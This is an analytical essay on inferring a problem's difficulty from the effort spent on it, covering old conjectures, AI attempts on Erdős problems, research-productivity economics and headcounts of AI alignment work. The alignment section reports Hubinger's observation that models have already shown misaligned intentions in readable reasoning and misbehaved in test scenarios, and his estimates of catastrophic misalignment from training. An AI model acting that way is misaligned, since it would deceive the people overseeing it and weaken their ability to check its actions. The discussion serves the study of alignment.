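A 2010 *New Scientist* article used the time taken to solve 18 mathematical problems to estimate a 50% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. Readers objected that the article counted only solved problems and ignored the growing number of mathematicians.

Hisano and Sornette tried to correct for both. They found exact dates for 144 of the roughly 160 conjectures on Wikipedia's list. By January 2012, mathematicians had settled 60 of the 144, and 84 were still open.

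The number of conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, so most conjectures are young, and any young conjecture that has been solved was solved quickly. Suppose conjectures really take 100 years to solve on average. With 2% growth, the ones solved so far would have taken only 33 years on average, so someone who looked only at those would think the wait was a third of its real length.

Wikipedia's list has the opposite bias. Conjectures usually become famous enough to list by resisting attempts to solve them, so the list probably omits many that were solved within a few years or decades. Hisano and Sornette therefore excluded every conjecture that had been open for less than 20 years, which left 42 solved and 80 open. A rate of 0.01 solutions per conjecture per year, combined with 2% growth, implies that a third of the conjectures should be solved, which is close to the observed 34% (42 of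 122).

The good fit doesn't show that all conjectures are equally hard. If their difficulties varied over many orders of magnitude, as in the log-uniform model, some would stay open for a very long time. But the number of conjectures has grown rapidly, so old ones are rare in the data whatever their difficulty, and most of these long waits wouldn't appear. Three other distributions fitted about as well as a constant rate, and about half a dozen solved conjectures didn't fit the constant rate at all.

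Hisano and Sornette forecast a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. That is the chance of solving a problem within 53 years at a rate of 0.01 per year, and P versus NP dates from about 1971, so the forecast seems to include 41 years that had already passed without a solution. For someone who knew in 2012 that the problem was still open, the same rate gives only an 11% chance of a solution by 2024. *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (Trefethen, 2026) reports that the problem was still open in August 2026, but this is hardly evidence against the rate, which implied an 89% chance of no solution by 2024.

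The data's main weakness is that they don't include how much effort went into each problem. Hisano and Sornette used world population to approximate the number of mathematicians. Population grew by about 1.8% a year, nearly as fast as the number of conjectures, so the number of people per conjecture would have stayed roughly constant. That could explain why a constant yearly rate fits, but this ratio is only an average across conjectures, so the data can't show whether the neglected ones were easier.

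### What "open" meant on the Erdős list

The mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website in 2023 to track Erdős's problems. By late January 2026 it listed 1,179 and marked 483 of them as solved. "Open" on this site roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and found none. It did not mean that anyone had tried to solve the problem. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of the problems listed as open.

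In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on all 700 problems then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports all the results, including the failures. The agent's own checker passed 212 answers, and mathematicians could grade 200 of them as right or wrong. Of those 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed, and another 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading of the question that often made it trivial.

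That left 13 useful answers. The agent had found five of them in the literature. It had worked out three more itself, but people later found those in the literature too. Only five were new, and three of those solved just part of a problem.

Checking the literature took the team longer than checking the mathematics. The count of new solutions fell from nine to five as the search went on. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) later put it at four.

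Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem #1089, apparently without its authors noticing. Problem #397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team's experts thought that none of the five new solutions was worth a research paper by itself.

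The eight problems with existing solutions stayed on the open list because nobody had connected those solutions to them, so their years there were no evidence of difficulty.

The agent solved the problems it found easiest, so we can't infer from its successes that the other 687 were also easy. How many easy problems it missed depends on how good it was. If it could settle half of the easy problems, the list contained about 26 of them, or 4%. If it could settle only a tenth, the list contained about 130, or 19%.

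Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In January 2026, he observed that solutions tended to be less difficult or novel when AI did more of the work. Solutions by AI alone were short and mostly followed a standard technique. Moderately complicated new solutions came from people and AI working together, with the AI supplying calculations or proofs of key steps. In the most difficult papers, people did most of the mathematics and used AI for tasks such as writing code and finding references.

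By the end of that month, Feng and colleagues listed eight problems that AI had solved fully on its own and three that it had solved in part. The list was provisional. It includes #281, which Tao had called perhaps the least ambiguous case of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Feng and colleagues note elsewhere in their paper that #281, too, was redundant with the literature.

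### From obscure problems to famous ones

Tao (2026) estimated on 17 January that AI tools succeeded on about 1–2% of the Erdős problems people tried them on. With more than 600 problems open, that still meant a fair number of solutions, but they were overwhelmingly to easy problems. He saw no sign yet that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

His estimate drew on a database of attempts by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, which includes failed ones. Its website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, warns that "solved" there means only that a model claimed a solution. If the 1–2% estimate relied on that label, the true rate was lower.

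Newer models soon solved harder problems. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this problem and two others that AI has solved, #146 and #183, as famous in their fields and the subject of many papers and partial results, so neglect cannot explain why the three had stayed open.

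To test AI on more problems like these, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He picked the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult, and the majority had received a lot of attention in recent decades. Epoch AI gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

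GPT-6 Astra, in a version OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68. The other four models solved none. (Epoch AI had underestimated Astra's prices, so the attempts that ran out of money had really spent $545–572. It therefore left out a third solution, which had cost $405.)

| Test | What the AI tried | New solutions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Feng and colleagues | 700 problems listed as open | 5 | 0.7% |
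| January 2026, Tao's estimate | Erdős problems in general | – | 1–2% |
| May 2026, a DeepMind team | 353 statements already written in Lean | 9 | 2.5% |
| August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 conjectures chosen for interest and difficulty | 2 | 3% |

The success rates are similar, but Astra's 3% was on much harder problems. The rates are also imprecise. Astra's two solutions in 68 attempts are consistent with a true rate of about 0.4% to 10%. In the May test, some of the nine statements were parts or variants of problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously resolved.

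Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures in at least one attempt. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved.

A model's repeated attempts at a problem help separate luck from difficulty in a way the history of mathematics can't, because the model can start each attempt with no memory of the last. Mathematicians remember their failures and read each other's papers, so their attempts aren't independent.

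| Conjecture | Astra's successful attempts |
|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

Astra solved #74 and #126 in all ten attempts, for less than $300 each time, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. This difference is very unlikely to be luck, and it is good evidence of timing because the conjectures and the budget were the same and only the model differed.

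Luck mattered more for #548 and #571. If each attempt has a one-third chance of resolving a conjecture, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time. So the 56 conjectures that Astra tried repeatedly without success may include a few like these.

The sweeps also make the remaining problems harder on average. Suppose a list of 700 problems contains 15 that a model has an 80% chance each of solving and 685 that it has a 0.15% chance each of solving. The first sweep should solve about 13 problems, including 12 of the easy ones. That leaves three easy problems, so a second sweep with the same model should solve only three or four problems in total. The success rate drops from 1.9% to 0.5%, although the model and the difficulty of each problem stay the same.

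If the model instead had the same 1.9% chance on every problem, it would do as well on the second sweep as on the first. Astra's record is much closer to the case with a few easy problems. The success rate from an early sweep is therefore a poor predictor of how the same model would do on the remaining problems, and a newer model that matches the old rate on those problems is probably better than the old one.

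People have been solving the easier problems for much longer. Trefethen speculates that problems still unsolved after a century of intense work tend to offer no "handle" to grab them by. He had in mind three of the Millennium Prize Problems.

### Sixty years from the same starting point

Some problems have turned out to have short solutions despite much failed effort. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that any network with enough connections must contain every possible tree of a given size (#548). Mathematicians had proved many special cases before Astra proved the whole conjecture, and Bloom describes its proof as surprisingly short and elegant. For #126, Astra found what appear to be three distinct proofs, all elementary and reasonably short. The failed effort on these problems was therefore poor evidence about how long or advanced a proof would have to be, though it may still have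 shown that a proof was hard to find.

Problem #1196 suggests that a short proof can be hard to find because everyone starts with the same approach. The problem, which Erdős posed in 1966, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. In April 2026, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics beyond school, used ChatGPT to solve it. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that, according to several commenters, everyone who had tried the problem began by restating it in the language of probability. ChatGPT instead worked with the problem in its original terms.

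Physics World reports that this route led to a proof of less than a page. The magazine attributes the probabilistic framing to Erdős, while Castelvecchi attributes it to later mathematicians. Both accounts say that the model did not use the starting point people had shared. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the result to a chess opening that everyone had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention".

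Suppose ten groups had each put one unit of effort into #1196 before 2026. Using the figures from the worked example of Wu's model, with half of all approaches valid, an observer who counted the attempts as ten independent approaches would have raised the probability that the problem was hard from 50% to 87%. An observer who knew that all ten attempts depended on the same reformulation would have stayed at about 50%.

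If difficulty means the total effort a problem needs, then finding the right starting point was part of the problem, and the problem was hard because nobody found one for sixty years. But the difficulty depended on who was looking. A good alternative may have been very hard to think of for specialists who had all learned to begin with probability, and it was apparently much easier for a solver without that habit. Anyone forecasting when the problem would be solved needed to know whether new people would bring new starting points, and they could not have learned that from the number of person-years already spent.

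The evidence that the starting point made the difference is suggestive but not strong. It relies on commenters' memories of what people had tried, and ChatGPT was also more capable than earlier models. A direct test would give the same model the probabilistic version of #1196 and measure how often it succeeds. If it succeeded as often from there, the shared reformulation was probably not what had held people back.

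Trying to prove a false conjecture is an even clearer case of a flawed approach. Mathematicians generally believed the unit distance conjecture was true, but the model disproved it using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Two of Astra's five solutions also went against what Erdős expected. One was problem #1, from 1931, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

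Time spent trying to prove a false conjecture adds nothing to effective effort, unless the failed proofs help people see where to look for a counterexample. An observer who is unsure whether a conjecture is true should therefore ask how much effort went into proving it and how much went into disproving it.

A reputation for difficulty may also reduce how hard a solver tries. Price and Kevin Barreto, a mathematics student at Cambridge, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, and they learned to prompt it to treat the problem as easier than it was. This was not a controlled experiment, and how far the observation applies to people is unclear. But if people react the same way, some famous problems have received less serious effort than their fame suggests.

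### The attempts nobody reports

Most of what people hear about AI and open problems comes from announcements of success. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's July 2026 public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which he published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026): "Successes are announced and failures are not." Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed. It is also often unclear how much an attempt cost, how much people helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

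*The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a survey by Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), shows the size of this bias. It covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution. These papers contained 717 records of named open problems.

| Status according to the papers | Records |
|---|---|
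| Conjecture proved | 329 |
| Conjecture disproved | 181 |
| Partly resolved | 93 |
| Still open | 103 |
| Unclear | 11 |

By this count, 71% of the problems were fully resolved, compared with 3% or less in the tests that recorded every failure. Some of the difference is probably real, because mathematicians choose problems they think AI can help with and work on them with it. But selective reporting could produce all of it. If only 2% of attempts succeed, and people post every success but only one failure in 120, then 71% of the posted attempts will be successes.

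The 510 claimed resolutions are also unverified. An AI model read the papers and labelled each problem from the paper's own description, and Jin and colleagues warn that some claims may contain errors or repeat earlier work. Their list of the fifty oldest resolved problems includes the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem and Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which mathematicians proved decades ago, and it lists the sum-product conjecture twice. The survey is good evidence of how often mathematicians now use AI on open problems, but not of how many problems AI has solved.

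Some researchers do report their failures. A team that included Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems, most of which involved improving on the best known value. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it improved slightly on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team needed a day or two. This suggests that many of the 23 had not been improved earlier because no expert had spent a few months on them. The improvements were small, though, so they provide little evidence about problems that need a complete proof.

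Better tools are not the only reason more Erdős problems are falling. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, Bloom's site changed 111 problems from open to solved, or between five and six a month. From late January to early August 2026, the number marked as solved rose from 483 to 565, or about 13 a month. In between, Bloom had added a comments section, which drew in many new people, and AI companies had started using the site as a test. So effort and tools increased together. (Bloom also added problems during this time, and some may already have been solved.)

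Mathematicians attribute much of the change to the tools. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports a general feeling among them that the reasoning ability of AI has gone through a "phase transition" within eight or nine months. This is only an impression, but it agrees with Astra's results on #74 and #126.

AI is also making correct solutions harder to recognise. Bloom says that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or ever will. Some of them may contain correct solutions to problems that are still marked as open. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the result is new.

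Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because AI now can. If others do the same, people will put less work into an open problem each year after 2026 than they did before. An observer judging the problem's difficulty would then need to know how many AI attempts had failed, and most of those failures go unreported.

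## Does needing more researchers for the same progress show that problems are getting harder?

Mathematicians keep poor records of how much effort they put into a problem. Records are better in industry, where firms report their research spending, so economists can compare effort with progress over several decades. In many industries, research effort has multiplied while progress has continued at about the same pace.

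Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, conclude from this pattern that ideas are getting harder to find. They base the conclusion on a measure called research productivity:

research productivity = growth rate of output / effective number of researchers

The output can be anything that research improves, such as crop yields or the productivity of the whole economy. The effective number of researchers is R&D spending divided by the average wage of highly educated workers, which is roughly how many such workers the money could hire. If a fixed number of researchers could keep output growing by the same percentage every year, research productivity would stay constant.

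### Eighteen times the researchers

According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues added up semiconductor research at about 40 firms and found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If the effort in 1971 counts as 1, research productivity fell from 35% to 35%/18, or about 1.9%, an average decline of 6.8% a year.

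The size of the decline depends on whose research is included. For the whole industry, the narrowest count gives an 8-fold decline and the broadest gives a 26-fold decline. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold decline, because Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

We can treat each doubling of chip density as a separate problem and measure its difficulty by the research it took. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, and on average each took about 14% more research than the one before. So later doublings were harder than earlier ones, but this doesn't mean any particular doubling became harder over time.

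Research productivity fell more slowly in the whole US economy than in chips, by about 5% a year. But the economy's productivity grows by only about 1.5% a year, so it takes decades to double. By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, each time it doubles, the economy needs roughly ten times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. The yearly decline is faster for chips mainly because the industry went through so many more doublings.

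In cotton, by contrast, research productivity rose by 1.3% a year between 1969 and 2009, as research on seeds and crop protection rose 1.7-fold while the growth rate of yields nearly tripled. But if only research on seeds counts, effort rose more than tenfold and research productivity fell by 3.4% a year. The conclusion therefore depends on whether developing pesticides counts as work on the problem.

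### What else could lower research productivity?

Falling research productivity shows that problems are getting harder only if the growth rate measures what the research achieved, the added researchers are as productive as the earlier ones, and they don't duplicate one another's work.

Measuring output as percentage growth greatly affects the result. A chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the number of transistors added per researcher each year rose about 165,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues accept that this is a convenient definition, and that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

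Output can also stagnate for reasons unrelated to research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of researchers who keep developing better seeds that farmers don't buy because they haven't heard of them or think they are too risky. Yields would stop growing even though the research had succeeded.

The added researchers may be less talented. Bloom and colleagues partly correct for this by measuring research effort by spending, since a less talented researcher usually earns less and so counts for less. The correction fails if wages don't reflect research ability. The researchers may also lack equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) argue that R&D capital is scarce, not ideas. They measure output by US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and find that the productivity of research labour rose by about 1% a year.

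Duplication can lower research productivity even when problems get no harder. Suppose 100 researchers each complete one project a year, and each project adds 0.1 percentage points to growth. The field then hires another 100 people, who unknowingly repeat the first group's projects.

| | Researchers | Different projects completed | Growth | Growth per 100 researchers | Effort a project needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
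| At the start | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 1 person-year |
| With duplication | 200 | 100 | 10% | 5% | 1 person-year |
| With harder projects | 200 | 100 | 10% | 5% | 2 person-years |

Research productivity halves in each of the last two rows, but the projects are harder only in the last row. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to find out what the researchers worked on.

Duplication is unlikely to explain the whole decline for chips. The growth rate stayed the same, so duplication could explain it all only if the researchers added since 1971, who made up 17 of every 18 by 2014, contributed nothing new. Bloom and colleagues tried a milder assumption, under which doubling the number of researchers adds only 68% to the useful work. Research productivity for chips then falls about 9-fold instead of 18-fold. For cancer, where they measured research productivity as years of life saved per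 publication, the same assumption turns a decline of 0.6% a year into a rise of 0.4% a year.

Better tools have the opposite effect of hiding increases in difficulty. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that ideas are getting harder to find but people are also getting better at finding them, and the growth rate depends on the balance between the two. Suppose the computers of 2014 made each chip designer twice as productive as in 1971. If nothing else had changed, then with 1971 tools the latest doubling of density would have needed 36 times as much effort as the first.

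### Are ideas harder to find, or is growth?

In the strongest reply to Bloom and colleagues, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to count ideas directly. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of private firms from 1977 to 2021 and found the same puzzle, with R&D rising threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. They then examined separately whether R&D still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

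Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. The ratio fell among publicly traded firms, so a study limited to those firms could reach the opposite conclusion. Fort and colleagues also found that when a firm raised its R&D spending by 10%, its patents increased by about 2.5% in the late 1970s and about 4.6% by the 2010s.

They also tested whether firms were producing fewer patents over time for reasons unrelated to how much research they did. They ran 18 versions, with different measures of patents and research, and found a clear decline in only two, but one of those two was the most direct version, which compares ordinary patents with R&D spending.

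Patenting is also still associated with growth. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points more in the first five-year period and 3.7 points more in the last. After the early 2000s, other factors increasingly held growth back. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, perhaps because very large firms keep competitors out. Asterisk attributes this to markets in which the most productive firms no longer gain enough market share. Neither explanation is well established.

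These estimates are not causal, and patents cover only some ideas. If firms don't patent the ideas that matter most for growth, those ideas could be getting harder to find even as patents become easier to obtain. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, avoid this problem by comparing R&D with productivity instead of patents. They find that the return on an additional dollar of R&D rose sharply in US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018.

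Bloom and Fort could both be right, because they measure ideas differently. Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas, each of its 100 researchers finds one more every year, and output grows at the same rate as the stock of ideas. Growth is then 10% a year. When the field has 2,000 ideas, it needs 200 new ones a year, and therefore 200 researchers, to keep growing at 10%. Research productivity, measured as growth per researcher, has halved, even though each researcher still finds one idea a year.

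This probably isn't the whole explanation. Fort and colleagues find that the stock of patents has been growing faster over the period, while the economy has not. Either newer patents contribute less to growth, or something else is slowing growth.

### Does knowledge grow linearly?

In the example, the number of ideas found each year rises with the number of researchers. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that knowledge has instead grown by about the same amount each year, while the number of papers has grown exponentially. If so, the average paper adds less knowledge each year.

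Kang and colleagues used 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million US patents from 1976 to 2020. Their measure, the knowledge quantification index, treats each paper as a belief and each citation as a sign that one belief builds on another. It compares how much information it takes to describe the citations with and without the structure they form. The difference, in bits, is the uncertainty that the structure removes, which they count as knowledge.

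The index grew roughly linearly for publications and patents, and within individual disciplines. Fields also had turning points, often around major breakthroughs, after which knowledge grew at a different steady rate. Kang and colleagues think people mistake these bursts for exponential growth.

The straight line may partly come from the measure itself. Information measures like this one tend to grow with the logarithm of a network's size, and the logarithm of something that grows exponentially grows linearly. The index could therefore grow linearly even if new papers were as valuable as old ones. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the index is new and not yet widely accepted, and that it doesn't account for the papers' content.

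As a separate check, they looked at 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant trend in the time from conjecture to proof. But they had only 32 yearly averages, ranging from 3 years to about 220, so they could easily have missed a moderate trend. As with Hisano and Sornette's conjectures, the number of years also doesn't measure the effort each proof took.

### What a field's trend says about one problem

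Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems in a field first, so research productivity can fall even if no problem gets harder, as with the AI sweeps of the Erdős list.

A field's trend is most useful for predicting the next problem in the same series. If each doubling of chip density has taken about 14% more research than the last, we can reasonably expect the next to take about 14% more again, unless chipmakers change their methods or approach a physical limit.

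For other problems, the differences within a field usually matter more than its trend. Bloom and colleagues followed 469 publicly traded firms over three decades, measuring research output by sales growth. Research productivity fell sharply on average, but it rose at about 12% of the firms.

The trend is also small compared with the usual uncertainty about a problem's difficulty. Suppose an observer thinks a problem needs between 10 and 1,000,000 person-years, based on similar problems solved ten years ago. If research productivity has fallen by 5% a year since then, and all of the fall reflects rising difficulty, the observer should multiply both ends of the range by about 1.7. The range still covers five orders of magnitude. Finding out whether anyone has seriously tried the problem, and whether their approaches could have worked, would usually narrow it a lot.

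## What does the effort spent on AI alignment say about its difficulty?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably act as intended. Estimates of how much work has gone into it are less reliable than those for computer chips. Researchers who know these estimates still disagree about how hard alignment is, with some expecting it to take ordinary engineering and others thinking it may be impossible.

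### Who has worked on it?

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His 2022 figures were 300 and 100. He estimated each organisation's staff by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and its published work, and then making what he calls an intuitive guess.

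His table also lists when each organisation started. Adding up the technical work year by year gives a total of about 3,500 person-years by the end of 2025. Although people have worked on alignment for 25 years, about 60% of that total dates from 2022 or later.

The early figures are too high, because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. For example, he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010, the year it was founded. A reader who remembered 2015 guessed that at most 30 people in the world were doing such research then, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

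The recent figures are probably too low. Another reader noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were higher than his old ones, and calculated that McAleese might still be undercounting by 50–100%. McAleese replied that a change in his model explained part of the difference, but conceded that he had missed some organisations. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he wrote that he suspected safety work had grown faster in universities than in the new organisations.

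The largest gap may be at the AI companies. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported a count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese's technical table lists 85 people at the first three and has no entry for xAI. Glass.ai used a broader definition of safety work, including security and protecting users' mental health. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called its figures too low, though none offered better ones.

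These headcounts include people who don't work on alignment itself. About a fifth of the people in McAleese's technical table work on AI security or on evaluations, which test what a system can or will do. Only eight still worked on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed agents reason, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ended its technical work in 2024. If alignment needs a breakthrough in that kind of theory, only a tiny fraction of the total effort is helping to solve it.

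### How much do a few failed attempts show?

By 2019, the field had done at most about 800 person-years of technical work, according to McAleese's table. That year, Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, and MIRI's researchers disagreed about what the field's failures showed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), he argued that trying a problem a few times and getting nowhere is weak evidence that it is really hard. In his experience of trying many problems, people often fail at first and then find a solution within ten years.

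He also thought that very hard solvable problems are rare. He expected that many algorithms problems made up at random would be impossible, many of the rest would take a year of effort, and many of those left would take ten or a hundred years. He named factoring large numbers as an exception, because people have worked on it for a very long time and keep finding slightly better methods. In a summary of their interview, Bergal (2019) wrote that he thought many theoretical problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible.

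Christiano thought this argument applied best to cleanly stated problems. A messy problem is less likely to be impossible, but more likely to need a lot of work. Alignment as a whole is messy, so the argument works better for the theoretical questions within it.

On his view, a long failure is also more worrying than a short one. Suppose that of 100 problems, 40 are impossible, 30 take up to a year, 20 take up to ten years and 10 take up to a hundred. After a month, nearly all the problems are still open, so failure is little evidence that a problem is impossible. After ten years, only 50 remain and 40 of those are impossible, so the probability of impossibility has doubled from 40% to 80%. In the earlier example with a log-uniform prior, 1,000 person-years had a 40% chance of solving the problem if it was solvable, so failure raised the probability of impossibility only from 20% to 29%.

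So it matters whether alignment has had the equivalent of one month or ten years of serious work. One month was easier to defend in 2019 than it is now, since researchers have done more than three times as much work since then as in all the years before. Most of the new work was empirical, though, and Christiano had given at least a one-in-three chance that people could work out a solution on paper in advance.

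Impossibility might also be less serious than it sounds. Christiano imagined learning that no method can align an AI system of any level of sophistication. He didn't think this would necessarily be very damaging, because some methods might still work almost all the time.

MIRI's researchers were far more pessimistic. As Christiano tells it, they rejected several approaches he liked because they thought those approaches missed the essence of the problem. He asked whether they had learned what the essence was from plausible solutions that had failed, and they more or less said yes. He replied that there had hardly been any candidate solutions, perhaps one.

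The number of failed approaches matters a great deal. Suppose each approach has a 30% chance of working if alignment has no deep obstacle and a 5% chance if it does. An observer who starts at even odds should put the probability of a deep obstacle at 58% after one failure and 95% after ten. Both sides could therefore be reasoning well from the number of failures they think have happened.

They would still have to decide what the failures had in common. In Wu's model, several approaches that share a mistaken assumption count as little more than one approach. MIRI claimed that the common cause lay in the problem itself, so new approaches would run into it too. Christiano had seen apparent obstacles weaken as people thought about them longer, and he wanted stronger support for the claim that an obstacle was unavoidable. Trying approaches that do not share the suspected assumption would help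 show whether the assumption or the problem caused the failures.

MIRI has since put less effort into mathematical approaches and more into persuading people to pause AI development. A problem usually looks harder when researchers quit working on it. But MIRI wants the pause to allow time to solve alignment, so its decision also reflects how soon it expects dangerous AI.

### Success with weaker systems

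By late 2025, researchers had successes to interpret as well as failures. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger thought that most large language models of the time were pretty well aligned, but he was still very worried about future ones.

To explain why, Hubinger used a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah, also at Anthropic. Its five levels are trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. If alignment only requires finding easily detected bad behaviour and training it away, Hubinger would place it at the steam engine level or below. He thought it was still very possible that alignment is as hard as Apollo, and was somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

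He argued that researchers had not yet reached the hard parts. People could still read a record of what a model had done and judge whether it was acceptable, but they would not be able to do this reliably once a system's actions became too complex for them to follow. Researchers had already seen models become misaligned, but these cases were easy to spot because the models' bad intentions showed in reasoning that people could read, and the models misbehaved in test scenarios.

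In early 2024, Hubinger had put probabilities on three ways that training might lead to catastrophic misalignment.

| Possible cause | Hubinger's probability of catastrophe, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, on a large enough scale | 5–10% |
| Rewarding a model for good results, which accidentally brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% |
| Rewarding a model for success at long tasks in the world, such as running a company | 20–25% |

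By November 2025 he had lowered the first figure to 1–5%, because companies had trained much larger models on text without seeing the problem. He did not lower the third. Companies had done little training on long real-world tasks, so the absence of trouble there was not reassuring.

The same reasoning applies to alignment as a whole. Suppose the models of 2025 had a 90% chance of seeming well aligned if alignment is easy, and an 85% chance if it becomes hard only later. Their good behaviour then lowers the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 49%. This early success is weak evidence that alignment is easy, much as failure during the 1,000 person-years of predictable work in the earlier example was no evidence of difficulty.

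A possible reply comes from Christiano's interview, where he imagined breeding a friendly animal slightly smarter than people, then working with it to breed a slightly smarter one. If alignment can proceed in such small steps, there may be no sudden change from easy to hard, and each success is some evidence about the next step. Hubinger also wants AI systems to do as much alignment research as possible, but he warns that people must first align the system doing the research, and that there may be too little time to leave the hard parts until that is done. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether difficulty rises gradually or jumps when people can no longer check what a system is doing.

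### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

Dearnaley (2026), in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, tried to convert Olah's scale into person-years. He counted only the safety work on steam engines, because people had useful engines long before they had ones that rarely exploded. For Apollo, he also counted the rocketry that led up to it.

| Problem | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment so far | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 |
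| Steam-engine safety | about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 1903–1972 | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP so far | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 |

He then asked how far the other fields had got after the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had safety valves and much of thermodynamics but most of the detailed work remained. By 10,000 person-years, in the 1880s, they had nearly finished. Rocketry reached 3,600 person-years in about 1945, with the V-2 missile. It reached 27,000 in about 1954, when most informed people would have said that a Moon landing was decades or generations away.

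Dearnaley thinks alignment is less finished than steam-engine safety was at the same point but more finished than rocketry was, so he concludes that the total work it takes will probably fall between the two. His gut feeling is that the field is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if one ignores the more routine work. Dividing his central estimate of 10,000 person-years spent so far by these fractions gives a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. Using his full range of effort estimates gives 18,000 to 270,000.

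P versus NP does not fit this order. Dearnaley estimates that solving it would take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, far less than Apollo, based on a deliberately arbitrary guess about how much of the work is already done. It ranks above Apollo on Olah's scale because it needs new ideas that few people are able to work on, so extra money would not help much. The scale therefore combines two kinds of difficulty, the amount of work needed and the shortage of people able to do it, and a problem could be high on one and low on the other.

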